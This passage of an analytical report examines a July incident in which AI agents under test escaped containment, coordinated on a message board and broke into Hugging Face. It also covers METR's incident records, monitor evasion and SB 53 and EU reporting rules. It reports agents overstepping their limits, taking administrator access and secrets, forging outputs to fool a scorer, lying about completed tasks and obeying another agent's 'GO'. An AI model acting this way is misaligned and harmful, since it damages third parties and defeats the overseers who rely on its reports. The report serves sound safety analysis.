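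The estimate doesn't fit easily with OpenAI's count. If at least 269 tasks are impossible, OpenAI's models have solved at least 71 of them. The most likely explanation is a difference in scoring. Wang and colleagues use a second AI model to check that an agent used the specified flaw. In their runs, GPT-5.5 retrieved the hidden data in 210 tasks but used the specified flaw in only 120 of them. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI left this check out. OpenAI could therefore have counted a task as solved when an agent used another flaw in the same program, even if the task was impossible in the intended way. The ExploitGym estimate may also be too high, or OpenAI may have used different settings.

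Errors could also run in the other direction, since some of the 198 tasks may be solvable but very hard. When Wang and colleagues raised the time limit from two hours to six, Claude Mythos Preview kept solving new tasks without levelling off. "Unsolved" is therefore a safer label for the 198 tasks than "impossible".

### What the 93% figure establishes

OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board came from the unsolved 198. If this counts distinct tasks, and *D* is the number of tasks discussed, then the share of unsolved tasks that came up on the board is 0.93*D*/198, and the share of the other 700 is 0.07*D*/700. Dividing one by the other gives

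(0.93 / 198) ÷ (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47.

An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as any other task. Since 93% is rounded, the true ratio could be anywhere from 44 to 51. Even if agents discussed all 198 unsolved tasks, they discussed only about 15 of the other 700, or 2%.

The ratio would mean much less if OpenAI counted messages instead of tasks, because a few agents that sent many messages could then account for most of it. The ratio per agent would also be smaller if OpenAI ran more agents on each unsolved task, and roughly half as large if it ran twice as many.

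Even a ratio of 47 doesn't show that impossible tasks made agents more inclined to cheat, because hard tasks also lead to longer runs. An agent that succeeds submits its answer and shuts down, while one that keeps failing may continue until its budget runs out. Suppose that every agent, whatever its task, has a 0.1% chance of stumbling on the board in any hour of work. An agent that works for 48 hours then has a 4.7% chance of finding it, which is 47 times the chance for an agent that finishes in one hour. Many of the July agents ran for several days, so these numbers are plausible.

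In this example, impossible tasks still cause the behaviour, but only by keeping agents running. If the cause is running time, a solvable task that takes two days is just as risky, and OpenAI would gain little by replacing impossible tasks with longer solvable ones. Removing impossible tasks should help a great deal if agents instead cheat because they conclude that a task is impossible.

Some evidence suggests that concluding a task is impossible itself affects what an agent does. The agent that founded the main board discovered that it could create folders in Artifactory and spent about seven hours testing what it could do with them. It then decided that its task was impossible, because the target program discarded the output of the faulty code, and only then used a folder name to ask other agents for help. Another agent reasoned, in the investigators' paraphrase, that since its task might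 be impossible, it would exploit some infrastructure as a backup. Wang and colleagues saw a milder version in a few runs of their own tests, where agents judged the specified flaw unusable and looked for entirely new ones.

OpenAI could test this with the runs it already has by comparing agents that have been working for the same length of time. For example, it could take all agents still running after ten hours and measure how many found the board in the next hour, comparing the share among those with unsolved tasks to the share among those with tasks that other agents had solved. If the shares are similar, time explains most of the ratio. The comparison would be imperfect because an agent still struggling with a solvable task after ten hours may also believe it is impossible.

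### Longer runs

OpenAI also reported that agents were more likely to join the board when allowed more reasoning. It charted the rates by level of reasoning effort, and some levels were far higher than any it offers in its products.

The comparison between reasoning budgets is potentially better evidence than the comparison between tasks, because OpenAI set each agent's budget in advance, whereas an agent's success or failure partly determines how long it runs. If OpenAI ran every task at every budget, task difficulty can't explain the difference between budgets, but OpenAI doesn't report whether it did. Its report also doesn't separate the two models, so the chart could partly reflect which model got the largest budgets. A table of participation by model, reasoning budget and type of task would settle both points.

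A developer that cuts runs short to prevent cheating will underestimate what its best models can do, which is what the test was meant to measure. In the six-hour experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 made almost no progress after the first 30 minutes, but Claude Mythos Preview was still finding valid solutions well after two hours.

### Production instructions and tools

After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model compromises systems outside its task during ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, it found that this "can drop" more than 100-fold when the model runs with the background instructions and the harness of a public product. (A harness is the software that connects a model to its tools.)

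This is the most encouraging result in OpenAI's report, and the hardest to assess. One passage credits the harness and instructions of ChatGPT, and another credits those of Codex. Neither passage names the model. A reader would need to know several things before relying on the result:

- Which model did OpenAI test? It stopped all use of the internal research model on 25 July, so a later experiment must have used another one.
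- How many runs were there with each set-up, and how many ended in a compromise?
- Did the tests include impossible tasks, runs of several days and a message board?
- Did the instructions or the harness make the difference? OpenAI changed both at once.
- Is 100-fold the average drop or the best case? "Can drop" would be true of either.

Showing that a behaviour has become much rarer takes many runs. Suppose that 5% of runs end in a compromise under the test instructions, and that none of 1,000 runs do under the production set-up. When something doesn't happen in *n* runs, the highest rate compatible with that result, at 95% confidence, is about 3/*n*. Here that is 0.3%, so the experiment would establish only that the rate fell at least 17-fold. To establish a 100-fold drop, to 0.05%, OpenAI would need about 6,000 runs without a compromise.

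A 100-fold drop in the share of agents that attack would also not make a break-in 100 times less likely when a developer launches many agents together. It would have left about seven of the roughly 700 attackers, and in July a single agent found both the credentials and the first way into Hugging Face's data. OpenAI would still have had to expect an attempt, though the damage would probably have been smaller because fewer agents would have followed the first.

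OpenAI's other results on safeguards are narrower. The company ran its auto-review model over stored transcripts from the incident and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each transcript tested. This shows that the reviewer can detect such actions, but the agents in the transcripts never had to respond to it. When OpenAI's network controls blocked an agent on 9 July, the agent found another way out. Only a live rerun can show whether an agent would stop when the reviewer refuses an action or look for a way around the refusal.

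Wang and colleagues did rerun the same tasks live on GPT-5.5 with one of the missing safeguards, OpenAI's standard safety filters, turned on. The filters blocked every attempt to develop an attack, in 88% of cases before the agent had used any tools. However, they were reacting to an assignment that was openly about hacking. The result doesn't show how well the filters would work on an agent that starts hacking on its own initiative during a harmless assignment, as one did in May while filling in a spreadsheet.

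### A different model

The July records allow a rough comparison between the two models in the attack. OpenAI searched for agents that had used the main board and found 1,074 running the internal research model and 122 running GPT-5.6 Sol. Wijk and colleagues estimate that, of the roughly 700 attackers, about 95% (665 agents) ran the internal model and 5% (35 agents) ran GPT-5.6 Sol. On these figures, about 62% of the internal model's agents on the board joined the attack, compared with about 29% of GPT-5.6 Sol's.

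Both groups could read the same messages, so the difference is some evidence that the internal model had a stronger tendency to join. But the figures are approximate, and GPT-5.6 Sol's agents may have had smaller budgets or arrived at a different time. The internal model's special training also can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-5.6 Sol's rate was 29%. That is high for a model that OpenAI sells to the public, even if these agents ran without its usual safeguards.

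Other developers' models vary in how they react to a task that looks hopeless. Wang and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro frequently decided that a flaw was unusable and stopped early. Opus 4.7 spent an average of 14 minutes on a task, compared with 70 for GPT-5.5 and 102 for Claude Mythos Preview. Stopping that early leaves an agent little time to find a message board. But Opus 4.7 also attacked a real company in one of Anthropic's tests, so giving up early on one kind of task doesn't guarantee restraint on another.

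### Base rates

A base rate is how often something happens across all the runs in which it could have happened. Anthropic's July review is a useful case because the company published the total, 141,006 test runs. Opus 4.7's attacks took up four of them. If the incidents with Mythos 5 and the internal model took one run each, there were six runs in all:

6 / 141,006 ≈ 0.004%, or about one run in 23,500.

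With only six cases, the 95% interval is wide, from about one in 64,000 to one in 11,000. It should be wider still, because four of the six runs involved the same confusingly named target and so were not independent. The count may also be too low, since the search missed at least one incident.

Even a rate of one in 23,500 matters for a large developer, which carries out a great many runs. At that rate, the chance of at least one incident passes 50% after about 16,300 runs, and a million runs would produce about 43 incidents.

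The rate of one in 23,500 applies to hacking exercises with an accidental internet connection, not to everything Claude does. Anthropic's later scan covered 481 million transcripts, most of which presumably recorded something else. At the same rate, they would have contained some 20,000 incidents, but the scan found no others as severe.

A low base rate can mean that a model rarely misbehaves even in situations that encourage it, or that it rarely encountered such situations. The Opus 4.7 incident suggests the second explanation. If the 69% rate from the unchanged replays also held in the original tests, four attacks imply that only about six runs reached a situation like the one replayed. Anthropic chose the replays from a run that had gone wrong, so 69% may be too high. For anyone planning to use the model, the rate in the situation they expect to put it in is more useful than the overall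 rate. A company whose tests often confuse real and fictional targets, for example, has reason to worry about the 69% however small the overall rate is.

OpenAI's agents faced temptation much more often than Anthropic's, because 22% of OpenAI's tasks had never been solved by any model. This difference may be one reason why hundreds of OpenAI's agents misbehaved and only a few of Anthropic's did, and it makes the two companies' incident counts a poor way to compare their models.

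### METR's questions, and the model nobody can run

On 28 July, the day before it agreed the terms of its inquiry with OpenAI, METR published a proposal for investigating, after a serious incident, what an AI system is inclined to do. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* summarises the proposal's questions, which concern the extent and character of the misbehaviour and its causes.

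| METR's question | Position in the July case |
|---|---|
| Which models took part, under what conditions and with which safeguards on? | Largely answered by OpenAI and the inquiry |
| How did the agents' reasoning change during the incident? | Studied by the inquiry |
| Did agents deceive people, or collude with one another? | Studied by the inquiry |
| Would they have done something worse in other circumstances? | Outside the inquiry's terms |
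| Did particular training runs reinforce the behaviour, and did it appear suddenly? | Studied only by OpenAI |
| Would the planned fixes deal with the cause? | Outside the inquiry's terms |

The inquiry covered the questions that an outsider can answer by reading transcripts. Most of the questions outside its terms require running the model or examining its training. METR had also asked for independent researchers to be able to run every model involved, reproduce the behaviour in similar situations, interview staff and search the training data for earlier examples. For the deepest investigations, it suggested removing parts of the training data and retraining the model to see whether the behaviour disappears. This would apply the same method of changing one thing at a time to training, but it would be far more expensive.

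METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and suggests publishing a narrower one first. The investigation published in August was roughly of this narrower kind, but the full one has not followed.

The proposal also asks companies to keep systematic records of incidents, which would help establish base rates. METR's *Frontier Risk Report* of May 2026 had documented 44 cases, across several developers, of agents deliberately acting against their users' intentions. These cases show that the problem isn't confined to one company. The developers would also have to publish how many comparable runs ended without incident before anyone could calculate a rate.

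For the July case, the main obstacle is that nobody can run the internal research model. OpenAI told Wijk and colleagues that it had deactivated and encrypted the model, and that even its own researchers couldn't use it. This was a sensible precaution, since the model had just helped break into another company. But OpenAI put the model into restricted storage and did not report destroying it, so the experiments are still possible. Researchers could run it on a network with no outside connection, against a replica of Hugging Face, and vary the tasks, budgets, instructions and message board one at a time. They would have to allow for the chance that the model detects that the target is a replica and behaves differently.

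## Deciding what the incident warns of

Until someone runs those experiments, people have to decide what the July attack warns of from the records that already exist. An incident is a warning of a particular danger only if it makes that danger more likely than it seemed before. Bayes' rule gives the size of the change:

odds afterwards = odds before × P(incident if the danger is real) / P(incident if it is not)

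Suppose a reader puts the chance of some danger at 10%, which is odds of 1 to 9. If the incident was ten times as likely to happen in a world with that danger as in one without it, the odds become 10 to 9, or about 53%. If it was equally likely either way, the estimate should stay at 10%, however alarming the incident was.

Evidence that takes one person from 10% to 53% sure moves someone who was already 95% sure only to 99.5%. This helps explain why some well-informed people were alarmed but not surprised. Toner (2026), a former member of OpenAI's board, wrote that AI developers had long expected such an incident and that the best scientists still don't know how to prevent one. *What Makes a Warning Shot?* argued that little about the hack was new, and asked why this one had caught people's attention.

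The July case could be a warning of at least four dangers:

| Danger | Main evidence from July | How much it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratories contain their agents poorly | A way out through a shared service, and weeks of missed signals | A lot about OpenAI, less about other companies |
| Attackers will use groups of agents | Agents broke into a live platform with nobody steering them | A lot about ability, nothing about attackers' plans |
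| Models break rules to finish tasks | Agents wrote that the attack was out of scope, then carried on | A lot, and it fits earlier cases |
| Models seek power or resist control | Agents collected far more access than their tasks called for | Little about motive, more about ability |

### A warning shot and an outlier

OpenAI used the phrase "warning shot" twice in its post of 26 August. It first called the incident "evidence that, without proper safeguards, highly capable AI agents are now able to" do the three things in the claim, just after warning that many other companies' models, including open-source ones, would soon be as capable. The quoted statement is about what agents can do without proper safeguards and leaves open how often they would do it. Near the end, OpenAI went further, writing that "today's model capabilities present the possibility of loss-of-control incidents".

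In its technical report, published the same day, OpenAI described the incident as "an outlier scenario involving a rare and unexpected confluence of events". The events it named were impossible tasks, models that persist over long runs, and messages that led other agents away from their goals.

The two descriptions are compatible, since unusual conditions can reveal an ability that a model has all the time. But "outlier" also suggests that a repeat is unlikely, and the evidence for that is thin. The chance of three conditions occurring together is

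P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B).

The chance of these conditions occurring together could be very small if they were independent, but in July they weren't, since an impossible task gives an agent more time to find a message board. OpenAI also created the first two conditions through its choice of tasks and reasoning budgets. A developer that runs hard tests with long budgets on a shared service should expect the same combination.

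### Poor containment at laboratories

*We have been warned* asked whether OpenAI had been careless or whether containing models this capable is fundamentally hard. There is evidence for both. OpenAI looks careless because it already had AI monitors reading the reasoning of many models in training and of most of its internal coding agents, but had not applied them to these tests. Its on-call staff also let the June run continue. But containment looks hard too, because the agents got out through previously unknown flaws and did so again soon after the repairs.

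According to the essay, neither answer is comforting. If the cause was carelessness, OpenAI can probably patch the problem for a while, but people may then forget the warning before the fundamental difficulties arrive.

Security specialists such as McKerchar and Thomas, who saw familiar failures or human decisions behind the attack, would focus mainly on containment and regard the remedies as largely known. The researchers cited in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) partly disagree, because they think better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents improve. The July record supports the researchers on this point, since a blocked agent looked for another way out, so each barrier has to withstand repeated attempts.

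The evidence about other laboratories is weaker. Agents from Anthropic, Google and Meta also reached real companies' systems during tests, but Anthropic's test environment was online by mistake. That shows poor containment, but a competent check of the settings would have fixed it.

### Attackers with groups of agents

OpenAI called the July incident "the first known case of an automated agent collective acting offensively without authorization". It expects criminals and hostile states to refine such groups of agents and use them deliberately, and advises companies to treat more sophisticated attacks as a credible near-term threat. Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) named public utilities, hospitals, financial firms and communications systems as at greater risk. Experts quoted by Defense One (2026) warned that later AI-enabled hacks could make the July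 breakouts look minor.

The July incident is good evidence of agents' ability to attack, since they spread through Hugging Face's systems without a person choosing their steps. A deliberate attacker might do better, because many of the July agents spent days on a check that wasn't in OpenAI's scorer. The incident isn't evidence of who wants to attack, but the 2025 campaign with Claude Code had already shown that state-sponsored hackers would use agents if they could.

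Cost may not limit the danger, because a focused attack would probably cost much less than the whole chain of events. JFrog estimates that the whole chain took 3 million GPU hours, which comes to $6 million at a rental price of $2 an hour. A government could easily afford that, but most criminals could not.

OpenAI has a commercial interest in this reading, because it sells AI and the reading recommends that defenders use more of it. Axios reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was in Washington that week pushing for the speedy rollout of the company's latest model. The advice may still be right. Hugging Face, which had no reason to flatter OpenAI, caught the intrusion with monitoring that used language models.

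Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* complained that few people seemed ready to acknowledge the implications of the attack. It reported that safety experts took the attack as a sign that OpenAI's models had reached a "critical" level of hacking ability. OpenAI has since written that its Astra-class models may have such abilities.

### Models that break rules to finish tasks

The July attack adds the most here because it fits a pattern that METR had already documented. For its *Frontier Risk Report*, published in May 2026, METR studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI during February and March. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which summarises the findings, says that agents facing hard tasks "routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions" to complete them or to appear to have done so.

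METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists the 44 cases behind this finding and where they came from.

| Origin | Incidents |
|---|---|
| METR's own tests of the companies' models | 18 |
| Anthropic's published reports on its models | 21 |
| An OpenAI blog post | 3 |
| Companies, anonymously | 2 |

Of the 44 incidents, 25 involved both overreach (knowingly going beyond the task's limits) and deception. In five, the agent took steps that could have fooled a user even on closer review. METR left out tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, which answers a common objection to such collections.

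The list is good evidence that the behaviour occurs in many settings, but we can't use it to estimate how often. METR quickly reviewed its tests, found more than 100 solutions that cheated, and picked its 18 cases as the most interesting. Nearly half of the list comes from Anthropic's own documents, so the count depends partly on how much each company publishes. An AI model, Claude Opus 4.7, did part of the severity grading, although seven of the incidents were its own.

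80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026), a podcast episode about the findings, reports that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts at one programming task once METR had made it hard enough. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 lied about completing an impossible programming task in 29% of samples, compared with 7% for the model before it. In another case, Opus 4.6 had to use a particular AI service, but its account had run out of credit. It noted that the scorer checked only outputs, then found a free model online and used that.

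In these cases, as in the July incident, the agent couldn't do its task as asked, understood a restriction, and had a way around it. The apparent motive in July was therefore familiar, though the incident was on a new scale. Ajeya Cotra, one of the three outside investigators, called it "orders of magnitude larger and more complex" than earlier cases, according to Defense One.

The influence of other agents also seems to have been new, or at least much stronger. In one case that OpenAI published, an agent considered running unauthorised code at Hugging Face but reasoned that it should not harm real infrastructure. Another agent then posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as authorisation and continued. A developer that tests agents one at a time would not see this failure.

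### Models that seek power or resist control

METR reported in its summary of its May findings that, outside artificial scenarios, it was not aware of agents taking egregious actions to gain long-term power.

The July incident comes closer to an exception than anything on METR's list. Agents made themselves administrators and took hundreds of stored secrets. OpenAI found that some had stopped reasoning about their own tasks and were collecting access, credentials and information because these might be useful to the group. Theorists have long predicted that AI systems would seek power in this way, because access helps with almost any goal. But as far as anyone can tell, the agents' underlying goal was still to pass a test within a few days.

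Other evidence suggests that the agents were not seeking power as a group. Some volunteered to have their own runs ended early for an experiment. Others refused to join, including one that called the attack "clearly unethical", and a few took destructive action to stop the transfer of private data. The investigators also found that agents rarely tried to deceive people. Julie Nicholson of the IT company Advania UK therefore overstated the case when she told Infosecurity Magazine that the real concern was how human the behaviour had become, with the agent choosing to deceive people and create false identities.

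A model patiently planning to take power would have had good reason to avoid a noisy attack that got it switched off, so the July attack was somewhat less likely if the model was such a planner. It was more likely if the model was a clumsy power-seeker that grabbed whatever it could reach. Without a way to weigh these two possibilities, the likelihood ratio is probably close to one, and the attack should barely change anyone's estimate of whether current models want power for its own sake.

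The July incident should change estimates of what such a model could do. A takeover requires both motive and means, and in July agents organised themselves, recruited others and forged records. They forged the records to fool an automated scorer, but a later group could use the same skills to deceive human investigators. A reader can therefore reasonably worry more about a takeover after July without believing that these agents wanted one.

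Loss of control doesn't require a desire for power either. For several days, OpenAI had no effective control over agents whose only goal was apparently a passing score.

### Whether agents could hide from an investigation

METR's *Frontier Risk Report* focuses on a "rogue deployment", meaning a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR concluded that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal one. It also concluded that they could not have hidden one of significant size from an active investigation, or kept it running against a high-priority effort to shut it down.

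Part of the evidence came from David Rein, a METR researcher who spent three weeks inside Anthropic playing a hostile Claude. Rein could disable or fool the company's monitors with modest effort. But if the monitors had also read Rein's notes and brainstorming, as they read a model's reasoning, they would have caught the attempt almost immediately. According to 80,000 Hours, Rein estimated that Anthropic would catch a real model within days, or at most weeks.

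Actual models were much worse at this than Rein. Their attempts to disguise suspicious commands made the commands stand out more. Given 16 good and 16 bad strategies for evading the monitors, Anthropic's best internal models could hardly tell which were which. That test was small, so a score of exactly half on its 32 items would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true accuracy anywhere from 32% to 68%.

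The July agents were not strictly a rogue deployment, because OpenAI had launched them. Their activity is still a useful check on METR's conclusions, and different stages of it bear on different parts:

- The first message board lasted nearly eight weeks, although staff noticed it within about two. This shows how long unauthorised activity can last when nobody pursues it, but METR's finding assumed that somebody would.
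- The agents' return to the internet after the early July repairs looks like resilience, but OpenAI had restarted the tests itself and newly launched agents found a new route.
- From 19 July OpenAI made a high-priority effort to stop the activity, and it has not reported that any agents survived by hiding.

So METR's conclusion about active investigations still stands. The July agents barely tested it, since they put little effort into hiding from people. On 23 July, OpenAI staff reported that they had shut down everything running on that family of models, but they then found another, little-used version still running and shut it down on 29 July. OpenAI doesn't suggest that agents had concealed it, but the same gap in record-keeping would make a hidden deployment harder to find.

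METR found no agent in its 44 earlier incidents that took effective steps to disable monitors or erase evidence from its logs. The July agents went further in one respect, by successfully forging outputs. But they planned the forgeries openly, so a monitor reading their reasoning could still have caught them.

METR also expected its conclusion to go out of date. It studied the agents of early 2026 and warned that more robust rogue deployments would become "substantially more plausible" in the coming months.

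### Legal thresholds

Laws offer another way to judge how serious an incident is, but most legal definitions are based on harm, and a warning shot by definition stops short of catastrophe. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires large developers to report "critical safety incidents". The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's analysis of the bill lists four kinds.

| Kind of incident under SB 53 | The July case |
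|---|---|
| Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and this results in death or injury | Not met; nobody was hurt |
| A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm | Not met; the law sets the scale at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage |
| Loss of control of a model causes death or injury | Not met; OpenAI lost control, but nobody was hurt |
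| A model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring | Arguable |

The fourth kind does not cover deception in "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". That exclusion probably doesn't apply here, though OpenAI might argue that a hacking test is such an evaluation. "This behavior" refers to deceiving the developer, whereas ExploitGym was designed to elicit attacks on one specified program.

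It is less clear that the agents deceived OpenAI in the sense the law requires. The law refers to deceiving the developer "to subvert the controls or monitoring". The agents forged outputs to fool a scorer, which belongs to OpenAI but isn't a person. They also forged administrator credentials that OpenAI's software accepted, which fits the law's wording fairly well.

The law firm Goodwin (2025) points out that the deception must also demonstrate "materially increased" catastrophic risk. The text reproduced in Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53* (2025) lists a model evading its developer's control as one way such a risk can arise. A regulator could cite OpenAI's own remark about loss-of-control incidents to argue that this condition is met. OpenAI could reply that nothing in July came near 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, though the condition concerns the risk and not the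 harm done.

Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), another law firm, lists only the first three kinds in its summary, so a reader relying on it would conclude that the July incident was plainly exempt. The firm says reports are due within 15 days of discovery, or sooner if there is an imminent risk of death or injury. If OpenAI discovered the incident on 20 July, when it connected its agents to Hugging Face, its report would have been due by 4 August. If the 27 June alert counts as discovery, the report was due by 12 July, while the attack was still going on.

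The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which OpenAI has signed, fits a case like July's better because it explicitly covers cyberattacks. Under the code, a company that learns its model was involved in a serious cybersecurity breach has five days to make an initial report. Counting from 20 July, the deadline was 25 July. Deadlines for other incidents range from two days, for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, to 15 days.

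The European rules may not apply, for two reasons. First, the code supports the EU's AI Act, whose own definition of a serious incident lists death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, disruption of critical infrastructure and breaches of fundamental rights. A break-in that exposes source code and credentials doesn't obviously qualify. Second, the Act's duties apply to models placed on the European market, and the internal research model was never placed there. GPT-5.6 Sol was on sale, so its smaller part in the attack may matter more legally than the unreleased model's larger one.

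### What laboratories and governments did

OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it intended to release. In late August it was resuming some research, but its largest planned training run remained on hold. Its other changes respond to different dangers:

- For containment, it is adding two separate layers of network isolation around high-risk agents, so that one compromised service should no longer open a way out.
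- For rule-breaking, it is training models to stop or ask for help when a task is broken, and to distrust instructions from unauthorised agents.
- For both, and for any future attempt to resist control, it now requires monitoring of the reasoning of all tool-using models at or above the level of GPT-5.6 Sol during training and testing.

OpenAI also changed who has to act on an alert. For the most severe alerts, responders should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. If this rule had covered the alert of 12:03 on 19 July, and staff had been paged at once, responders would have paused the tests by about 12:33. They actually began stopping them five hours later.

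Training against rule-breaking may teach a model to avoid only the violations people detect, a risk Carlsmith described. OpenAI has not published results showing that its new training prevents this.

Pressure for an outside inquiry began within days. On 24 July OpenAI told Fortune that its own review would have external advisers and oversight from its Safety and Security Committee, a body of the OpenAI Foundation's board. On 10 September Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, opened an investigation explicitly about the incident, as Solender and Curi (2026) first reported in *Scoop*. *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Hawley gave the company until 1 October to answer 16 questions and said it was reckless to continue testing after detecting the behaviour.

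Hawley criticizes the July incident mainly as a containment failure. A Senate inquiry could be valuable in investigating that failure, because it could ask for staff messages and decisions that METR and Redwood's terms excluded.

Other politicians drew different conclusions that week. ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026) reported that Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat, cited the attack when he asked OpenAI to give federal cybersecurity agencies immediate access to information about its models' risks. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban "superintelligent AI" and pause advanced development until a federal regulator sets safety rules. Sanders said the technology was escaping its makers' control.

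The bill is harder to attribute to July alone, because ABC News linked the lawmakers' concern partly to Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic that week and accused Anthropic and OpenAI of putting competition ahead of safety. The same is true of the White House's requirement that AI companies disclose security incidents, because several developers had announced break-ins by the time it was reported in October.
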